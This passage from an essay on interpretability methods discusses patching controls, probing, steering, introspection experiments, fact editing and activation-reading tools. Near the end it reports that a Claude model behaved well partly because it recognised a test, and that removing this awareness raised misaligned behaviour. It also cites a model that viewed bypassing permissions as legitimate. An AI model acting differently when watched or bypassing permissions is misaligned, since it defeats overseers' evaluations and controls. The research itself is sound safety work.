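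The score can also misrank circuits without zero ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared altered circuits with each other, using activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse one higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. In many of these misranked pairs the circuits differed only slightly, but in more than a thousand of the InterpBench pairs they differed by at least 5 percentage points. A circuit search that relies on this score can therefore discard a better circuit after finding it.

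Researchers can also use known circuits to check written explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces *AgenticInterpBench*, which labels the role of 163 components in 84 circuits so that researchers can compare an AI agent's explanation of a component with what the component does.

### An order for the checks

When a result is null or strange, it makes sense to start with checks that have one exact right answer and need only a few prompts. Statistical checks need more data, and they are wasted if the software is reading the wrong activation.

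1. Different prompts give different activations. If they don't, every later number is meaningless. Activations should also be identical at any token before the point where two prompts start to differ, because a language model of this kind processes each token using only the text up to it. Zavattari and colleagues checked both.
2. Patching a run into itself changes nothing. The patch carries no new information, so any effect comes from the procedure. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a model represents people's demographic identity, included this check for a few pairs of each type.
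3. Patching everything reproduces the other run. A hook that never runs would pass the previous check, but it would fail this one. So would a patch at the wrong layer or token. The researcher needs the clean and corrupted results first, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also recommends confirming that the corruption changes the model's behaviour.
4. The parts sum to the whole. This is the time to divide the residual stream among components, because the total is now trustworthy. The rule applies to what components write to the residual stream. Patching effects need not add up.
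5. The positive control passes. The earlier checks show that the software works, but not that the measure can recognise the property in question at this site.
6. Another outcome moves. If the patch shifts something else that it should affect, the patch works, and the researcher should look for saturation or a patch that comes too late.
7. The sample can detect the effect. This comes last because the calculation needs a realistic estimate of how much the results vary, which only a working measurement can provide.

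For the last check, a common approximation for the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × s / √n

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the effect across prompt pairs, and *n* is the number of pairs. With Llama's standard deviation of 0.31 and 23 pairs, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.18, more than twice the effect in OLMo-3. Detecting an effect of 0.083 would take about 110 pairs.

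Even 110 pairs would not have made the Llama experiment conclusive, because saturation shrinks the effect itself. Reblitz-Richardson used saved results to estimate what a larger run could achieve and concluded that no feasible number of pairs would settle the question, which avoided a pointless run.

### Two patching results that need these checks

Senthil Kumar's study shows why it is useful to patch a run into itself. Qwen3 models can either reason in writing before they answer or answer directly. Senthil Kumar gave them 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as using no commas, and collected cases where a model obeyed in one mode but not in the other. Senthil Kumar then patched activations from the successful mode's prompt into the failing mode and had the model answer again. This corrected 32% to 58% of failures on instructions about exact form, depending on model size, but only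 14% to 40% on instructions that need planning. Senthil Kumar interpreted the difference as a sign that the information needed for exact form is more often recoverable from the prompt's activations.

According to the study's appendix, however, the prompts for the two modes are identical until the very end, where the direct mode adds an empty reasoning block. The patches covered only the shared tokens. Activations at those tokens cannot depend on what comes later, so they should be the same in both modes, apart from rounding. If so, each patch replaced activations with the same values, and something else must have restored the answers.

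Rounding may be the cause, since a tiny numerical difference can change one word, and then everything the model writes after it. The failures on exact form occurred in the reasoning mode, which produces more text and so more chances for this to happen. Rounding is also consistent with the finding that patching attention, MLP blocks or the whole residual stream restored almost the same share of answers (40.0% in all three cases for planning instructions in Qwen3-4B), and that depth made little difference. Senthil Kumar had checked that the tokens lined up in all 541 prompts. A control that patched each run with its own activations would have shown how many answers change even when the activations stay the same.

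Marín's patching experiment raises a similar doubt about a null result. Marín replaced the residual stream in the wrong-answer run with that of the right-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's logit this restored. The average score was about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B. In Mistral 7B it was small and varied widely. In StableLM-2 1.6B it was around 1 at every layer, and 1.38 for one group of questions. Marín found that the software had misaligned the layers in StableLM-2 and excluded that model, but kept the null result for the other two.

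Patching in all the activations from another run should reproduce that run. Marín's method section describes two runs that differ only in their last token, so the activations at all earlier tokens are identical. Replacing the residual stream at the last token, at any layer, should therefore reproduce the rest of the right-answer run, and a working patch should score exactly 1 at every layer, including the first. None of the three models scores 1 at every layer, and the two that Marín kept are further from 1 than the one excluded.

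One possible explanation is that the experiment used Marín's sample questions, which have answers of a sentence or more. The runs would then differ at several tokens, and patching only the last one need not give a score of 1. Until someone confirms which version the experiment used, the null result is not evidence about how LLaMA-2 or Mistral handles wrong answers.

A null result that passes all seven checks is evidence that the model lacks the effect, but only for effects above the detectable size, at the tested site and on the tested prompts. Backup components may still have hidden the effect, and a null result from a deletion counts only if a refitted probe also fails. Reblitz-Richardson reports the detection limit as part of the result. In OLMo-3, the directions for refusal and for moral judgement showed no overlap above a cosine of 0.10, at a site where the 95th percentile for random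 directions was 0.41.

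## When a model fails a task, what can its internals show about why?

Small language models are bad at counting letters. Asked how many times "i" appears in "distribution", a model may answer 1, although the right answer is 3. If the software and the measurements have passed their checks, there are four likely explanations:

1. The model never represents the information it needs, which here is the spelling of the word.
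2. It represents the spelling, but later layers don't use it.
3. It works out the right answer, but later layers suppress it.
4. It could answer correctly, but the prompt, the answer format or the scoring prevents it.

Each explanation predicts different results.

| Explanation | Probing | Patching | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never represented | Fails at every site, although the same probe passes a positive control | Inserting the information from a run that has it can restore the answer | Helps only if it supplies the information, for example by spelling the word out |
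| Represented but not used | Succeeds at some site, often an early one | Swapping the information at that site leaves the answer unchanged | Helps if it makes the model bring the information forward, for example by listing the letters first |
| Computed, then suppressed | The answer itself is decodable just before the reply | Removing a late component brings the right answer back | Helps if it weakens the pull of the wrong answer |
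| Prompt, format or scoring | May succeed or fail | An activation from a prompt that works may restore the answer | The same model reliably answers correctly |

More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. Changing the prompt is a sensible first step because it takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals. If the model then answers reliably, it has the ability to do the task, regardless of what the probes found under the original prompt.

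### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied letter counting in twelve open models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The study used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. The models had to give the number as the next token, with no written working.

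The models scored close to the 33% that guessing would give. Qwen and Gemma answered 1 almost every time, while LLaMA spread its answers nearly evenly over the three numbers. The versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

Datta and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each letter at each layer. No word appeared in both the training and test data. At the last token of the word, the probes predicted the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, they exceeded 90% on single tokens in the early layers but stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The probes could decode the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

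These results are good evidence that the models have information about spelling, but they are harder to compare with the models' own 33%. The probes' data also included words without the letter, and few words contain a rare letter more than once. For such a letter, the task may only have been to distinguish 0 from 1, where guessing gives 50%.

### Is the probe doing the counting?

Datta and colleagues conclude that models "frequently compute the correct answer internally". The main objection is that a probe trained on correct answers may compute the answer itself. Each of their probes was trained to count one particular letter, whereas the model has to work out which letter to count from the prompt. If the activations represent a word's spelling in general, a probe for "i" can add up the traces of each "i".

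They ran no control tasks, reasoning that a probe cannot memorise words it has never seen. That addresses memorisation, which selectivity measures, but a probe that has learned to add up letters will also work on new words.

Two further controls would help. The first applies the "i" probe to prompts that ask about "t". If it still predicts the number of i's equally well, it is decoding the spelling rather than the answer to the question. The second trains a probe on prompts about some letters and tests it on prompts about others. It should succeed only if the activations represent the requested count in the same form across letters.

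An intervention can also answer the objection, because its result depends on how the model's own layers process the activation. A researcher could change the activation along the probe's direction so that it indicates 3 instead of 1, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. If it does, the later layers can use the information the probe detected. If it doesn't, and the change was large enough for a second probe to detect, the information may be present but unused at that site.

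### Did later layers suppress the right answer?

The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. This method applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly and tracked this quantity through the layers:

gap = probability of the answer given − probability of the correct answer

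The gap grew mostly at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points, its MLP block added 8, and the previous layer's MLP block added 4. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP block added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the growth.

However, the gap would probably have grown even if the model had never worked out the count. Early in the network, the logit lens often gives neither answer much probability, so the gap starts near zero. It must end above zero because the model answered every prompt in the sample incorrectly. The evidence would be stronger if the correct count had been more probable than the wrong answer at some layer and less probable at a later one.

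The patching results add little. No attention layer consistently restored the right answer, and the typical effect was under 5%. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B opposed the right answer. Inserting its clean activation moved the output in the wrong direction by 10% to 15% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. But GPT-2's negative name movers also oppose the right answer on a task that GPT-2 nearly always gets right, so the presence of such a head doesn't by itself explain a failure.

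Datta and colleagues also patched only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt, so these runs don't show what happens when it fails. For a model that nearly always answers 1, the right answer to most of these clean prompts was probably 1. They weighted larger effects more heavily in their averages. If one score is −0.4 and nine are −0.02, the ordinary average is −0.058, but theirs would be −0.28.

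They report no ablation, which would be the most direct test. It would involve removing the suspected components and measuring accuracy on a set of prompts in which each answer is equally common. A large rise in accuracy would show that the right answer had been available and that these components had blocked it. A drop in how often the model answers 1 would not be enough, because the model would still score 33% if it then guessed. Without such a result, the evidence best supports the view that the models represent spelling but make little use of it, though suppression remains a reasonable hypothesis.

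### When the prompt forbids the working

Arithmetic gives a clearer example of a prompt that prevents a model from answering correctly. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model got 84.6% right when it wrote out its steps (a chain of thought), but 8.7% when told to give just the number.

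They saved the activations from the written reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, at the last token of the direct prompt. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one patch led to the right answer. These included 205 of the 211 questions on which the written reasoning had failed. They conclude that the activations often contain enough information to solve the problem, even when the model's reasoning goes wrong.

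The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it looks because each question allowed roughly 2,700 patches (a chain of about 170 tokens, patched at 16 layers). If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on over 99% of questions. The share of patches that worked is more informative, and it averaged 12.6% where the written reasoning had failed. Part of the effect also did not depend on the content of the activations. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still gave the right answer.

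A simpler explanation for many of the successes may be that the patch led the model to write out its reasoning. After a patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, which is little better than without a patch. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), even though most of the arithmetic is done before the last quarter.

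Many of these patches therefore seem to have worked by overriding the instruction not to show any steps. The model scored 84.6%, so it could already solve most of the problems, but the prompt prevented it from doing so. Even where patches succeeded on questions that the written reasoning had failed, they may only have given the model a second attempt that happened to go better.

### Directions that depend on the right answer

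In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas extended this experiment to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, word order and film recommendations. They first trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation would produce the right answer. The probes' average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

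Since activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this:

- **Random label for each position:** every activation at a given position in the chain gets the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by detecting position.
- **Shuffled labels within each position:** the real labels are shuffled among activations at the same position, which keeps that position's success rate but breaks the link to individual activations.

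The control probes averaged 0.62 and 0.55 on LLaMA, and 0.60 and 0.53 on Qwen. Position therefore explains only a small part of the real probes' scores. The exception was Qwen's probe for judging causes, which scored 0.52, no better than the first control.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question. They averaged the activations that had produced the right answer and subtracted half the average of those that had not. Before the model replied to the direct prompt, they rotated its last activation to point in this direction.

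| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct prompt, direction for that question | 85% | 86% |
| Direct prompt, average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

With a separate direction for each question, the model did better than when it wrote out its reasoning, and it generated 19 tokens on average instead of about 200. But this doesn't show that the model had the answer under the direct prompt, because building each direction required the right answer. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chooses between two or more fixed options. If B is correct, the direction comes from activations that made the model answer B, so it may simply push the model towards B.

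Activations from failed attempts support the same conclusion. Rotating activations towards the average of these cut LLaMA's accuracy to 7% on true-or-false logic questions, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the replies may have contained no readable answer, which also counted as wrong. A useful control would be to build a direction for a wrong option by the same method. If rotating towards it made the model choose that option just as reliably, the direction would be encoding the chosen answer rather than a way of solving the problem.

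Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but accuracy stayed at the level of the direct prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable direction exists for most questions, but not that the model could find it without help.

Two arithmetic tasks provide better evidence of an ability that the direct prompt had blocked. The average direction raised LLaMA's score from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multistep arithmetic, and Qwen improved by a similar amount. The direction is an average over hundreds of questions, so it cannot contain the answer to each one.

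### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

Models can also fail to state facts that they seem to hold. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by collecting many possible answers to a question and checking whether a score ranks the correct ones higher:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

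One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Ranking the answers by probability put the correct one higher in three pairs, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 3/8. A probe on the model's activations ranked all eight pairs correctly, so its K was 1.

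Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internals gives a higher K than any score based on its outputs. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

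The objection that the probe itself computes the answer is weaker here than for letter counting. Nobody can work out who wrote a particular book from the wording of the question, and a probe trained on 2,000 other questions has no way to learn it. Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that appeared in the test set and, for marriages, any that contained the same fact in reverse.

The probe might still have learned a general cue. In its training data, the correct answers were the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from more random sampling, so it could have learned to score likely answers higher. That would not explain its success with correct answers that the model never produced, since those were very unlikely. But these were also the only answers that the researchers added by hand, and the probe may have detected that difference. Adding a wrong answer by hand, such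 as the author of a different book, would test this.

Even if the probe passes that test, it measures whether the model recognizes a correct answer when given one. It reads the activation after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer, so it doesn't show that the answer was available when the model had only the question. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

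Changing the prompt brings out some of this knowledge without a probe. In every test, the best output-based score came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct. If a model does well on that question but rarely produces the answer itself, it has trouble recalling the fact rather than simply lacking it.

### Why "did not" is safer than "cannot"

The letter-counting results support a claim such as "these twelve models scored close to chance when asked for a count without written working". The claim "language models cannot count letters" is much broader, because it also covers bigger models, later models and every possible prompt. A single model that counts reliably would refute the broader claim, but the narrower one would still be true.

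*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly, but ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still made errors on slight variations of the question. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such models fail, and newer models have since come out. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. A correct answer to a famous question is therefore weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

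Models have improved faster at direct arithmetic. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models do better if they first produce meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Without filler, GPT-5.2 scored 23% and 33% on the two tasks. GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on both, with 98.5% on multiplication. Selection effects may have influenced both models' results. A researcher who tested only GPT-5.2 and concluded that language models cannot do these tasks would have been wrong within a few versions.

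Problems with recall were still common in larger models in early 2026. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only prompts and replies. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly.

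The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but it counted as known only if the model correctly answered all four questions about it, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. A model with an independent 93% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right only 75% of the time. So "could not recall" here means the model missed at least one of the four questions, and it may have answered the other three correctly.

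## Do findings hold for new prompts, other models and practical uses?

Findings about a model's internals may not hold for new prompts or other models. A probe may work only on prompts that resemble its training data, and a method that controls Llama's behavior may have no effect on Qwen. Even a finding that holds across prompts and models may not help with the practical task that motivated the research, such as correcting a false fact or predicting when a model will misbehave.

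### New prompts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested how well probes on Gemma-2-9B work on altered prompts. For each of eight tasks, they trained probes on up to 1,024 ordinary examples and tested them on 300 altered ones. They translated the prompts for three tasks. For three others, they changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two tasks used deliberately extreme versions of standard tests of grammar and logic.

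On the altered prompts, plain logistic regression on the activations did better overall than probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder. There was good reason to expect the features to help, because many of them seem to stand for recognisable concepts, so a probe built from a few of them should depend less on accidents of the training data.

One of the features shows what went wrong. It was automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. The label was too broad, because the feature tracked an English phrase and not the idea of a living room.

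To check whether the probes had relied on irrelevant features, they also had another language model rank each probe's eight features by relevance, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of the three tasks they examined, this raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than it had fallen when the prompts changed. Most of the drop seems to have come from relevant features that did not carry over to the new prompts.

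Sometimes a probe succeeds because of an incidental pattern in its dataset. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Logistic regression also picked up on punctuation. Held-out examples from the same dataset cannot reveal this problem because they share the pattern. A more useful test changes something that should not affect the result if the claim is right, such as the final character here or the language in the living-room task.

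### Other models

A model given a few examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short", will usually continue the pattern. Two steering methods try to represent the task as a vector that can replace the examples. Researchers get a task vector by copying the residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples, then patch it into a prompt without any. They compute a function vector by summing the average outputs of selected attention heads, then add it to the residual stream.

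The studies that introduced these methods tested only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which the vector recovered more than half, or more than 90%, of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

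| Method | More than half | More than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

These figures overstate how well the methods work because they use the best layer for each combination. The "best settings" row also uses the best of many combinations of strength and number of heads.

Function vectors rest on the idea that a handful of attention heads carry the task. This idea fits GPT-J, an older open model, much better than it fits Mistral-7B on the capital-cities task. In GPT-J, performance levelled off after about ten heads. In Mistral-7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

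Da Silva and colleagues found a similar problem with DoLa, a method meant to make models more truthful. DoLa uses the logit lens to favour words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. In the models where the researchers traced the probabilities, correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to distinguish them.

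They looked for an explanation in the models' size, number of heads, vocabulary and other design features but found no clear pattern, although task vectors did work fairly well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. For now, the only way to know whether such a method works in a new model is to try it.

### Introspection in Claude and Llama

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes detect a change to their own activations. Lindsey computed a direction for a concept, added it to the residual stream, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the reply met four conditions:

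- It stated that there was an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It did so before the model had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.
- It stayed coherent.

At the best layer and strength, the two models met all four conditions in about 20% of trials. Other Claude models did worse. Models without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, did not show this ability. These results did not establish whether the ability occurs in large assistants in general, in models with Anthropic's training, or only in the strongest Claude models.

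An independent researcher tested the general version on Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open models, using two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths. None of the 400 trials met all four conditions, and the model never reported an injection in the 80 control trials, which had none. Weak injections left the text coherent but the concept did not appear, while strong ones made the model name the concept in the middle of gibberish. Trying finer steps in strength and three other layers did not change the results.

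The 400 trials consisted of 20 for each combination of concept, strength and prompt. If Llama had matched Claude's 20% success rate in one combination, the chance of seeing no successes in those 20 trials would have been 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. With a success rate of 5%, that chance would have been 36%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Llama's success rate was lower than Claude's under the conditions tested, but weaker evidence that it was zero.

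The null result counts against the broader claim that any sufficiently large assistant can introspect in this way. It doesn't refute Lindsey's finding, which concerned two Claude models. Repeating the experiment on those models requires access to their activations, and Anthropic has not released their weights.

The experiment does not conclusively refute even the broader claim. It used a compressed version of Llama and different injection software, and it tested only two concepts, which may be too few. It also had no positive control, such as a model known to pass the test with the same software. Strong injections changed what the model wrote, so they clearly reached it, but the compression or the software could still have disrupted something that a subtler effect depends on.

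The four conditions are also strict, so a model might register an injection and still fail the test. Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models could detect that something was unusual without identifying the concept. Macar and colleagues reported that suppressing certain internal features makes models detect injected concepts more often.

The researcher who ran the Llama experiment tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, perhaps from how it shapes Claude's character. The null result in Llama doesn't establish this, because Llama and Claude differ in many other ways. A better test would compare versions of one model that differ only in their post-training.

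### From locating a fact to changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, using 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising in which the noise is added to the subject of the sentence. They measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers.

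They then edited the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer, and measured success as

(probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

where both probabilities are those of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was near zero at most layers and −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

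These percentages partly reflect how little variation there was for tracing to explain, since average edit success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, editing methods, models and datasets, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The high success rates also support their main point, because they show that an edit can override a fact at layers where tracing does not find it.

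Tracing identifies activations that can restore an answer, while an edit only has to make some layer write a stronger signal for a different answer. When Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing, by adding noise to the subject and editing the model to restore the true answer, the tracing results did predict editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

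Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows that researchers have found the part of a model responsible for a behavior. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and steered them to make the model more truthful. With the original steering method, steering these heads worked far better than steering random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and both came close to the result of training all the heads.

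They also tried 24 single heads at random. Five worked as well as training all the heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. An effective edit can therefore show that a site can control truthfulness, but many other sites may be able to as well. The heads chosen by probes did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, so they may still differ from the others in some way that tests on free-form answers don't reveal.

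Later work suggests that location matters more when the aim is to erase information than when it is to override it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. Applying a simple method to the correct weights made the details much harder to recover.

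This is good evidence that an accurate location would help, but ordinary training does not confine facts to a known 5% of the weights. Other results are also more encouraging than Hase's. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a few located attention heads can remove a targeted capability. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that editing located layers helped models that handle images and text selectively forget particular people. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one input when choosing which weights to change. This seems to fit the mixed record better than relying on that evidence or ignoring it.

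### Predicting what a model would have done

Understanding why a model did something should help researchers predict what it would do in a slightly different situation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used this idea to test tools that read activations.

They first collected odd behaviours from ordinary use. For example, in 26 of 30 replies explaining a function called randomNum(max, min), Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns. An AI agent investigated each behaviour by editing the prompt and sampling new replies. When it renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

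Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction task. A second AI model, the predictor, saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Edits that had shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points counted as having an effect, and those that had shifted it by at most 15 counted as having none. Some predictors could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

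- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of each activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, with a short label for each.

The table gives the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
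|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. More requests, better prompts and a different target model did not change the conclusion.

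The predictors used the tools, which sometimes helped. But the tools' output usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting the two. In the natural-language autoencoder's output, a judge model found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect. Weaker hints were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation alone.

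Some hints were misleading. Gemma once looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, because the name was a default value in an unrelated tool's description. The predictor's answer was that Gemma would choose the same channel if the default changed. This was wrong, and it happened because the autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests called auditing games, in which an investigator tries to discover a hidden quirk that researchers have trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this training leaves unusual concepts in the activations, which the tools can detect. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is often an unremarkable detail of the prompt.

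Karvonen and colleagues tested a common defence of these tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. They took four published examples and asked two older Claude models to explain each behaviour from a short description. For every example, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But the researchers wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

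The prediction test also favours someone who reads the conversation, because it covers only causes that an edit to the prompt can change. A tool might be more useful when the cause is not visible in the conversation. The test excluded patching and steering because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. The test therefore provides little evidence about the value of those methods.

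The result matters for the safety reports Anthropic publishes with its models, because those reports use similar tools. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them without that view, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive unless an intervention supports them.

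### Is success on a practical task enough?

One response to these disappointments is to judge methods by what they achieve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a larger goal. Success on a good proxy would convince a researcher that they had made progress towards that goal. Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and developing new ones only if those fail.

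Their main example of what goes wrong without a proxy is their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the autoencoders reproduced activations, but learned little about whether the features were useful. They learned more by testing a prediction that probes built on these features would perform better on new data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false.

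Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is evidence about the larger goal only if rival explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail elsewhere have been ruled out. They cite the same failure of sparse-autoencoder probes. In their view, the training data did not determine which features should carry over, so good scores on similar data gave no reason to expect good scores on different data.

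The auditing games support this reply. Tools that were good at finding implanted quirks did not help to predict ordinary behaviour, apparently because they had succeeded by detecting traces of the implanting. But the games also support Nanda's approach, because only another practical test exposed the problem, as with the sparse-autoencoder probes.

The dispute matters most when nobody can check the answer directly. Nanda and colleagues describe an evaluation in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The original 0% was too low if the subtraction only stopped the model from recognising the test, but some or all of the 8% could be an artefact if the subtraction also caused misaligned behaviour by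 disturbing the model in other ways. The result's practical value depends on telling these explanations apart, for instance by subtracting other directions of the same length.

How much researchers need to rule out depends on how they will use a finding. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only a representation that keeps the classes linearly separable, while steering needs the right subspace and editing a fact needs the individual elements within that subspace. A probe can therefore be good enough to flag harmful requests even if its direction would work poorly for changing how the model handles them.

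## Which words does each kind of evidence justify?

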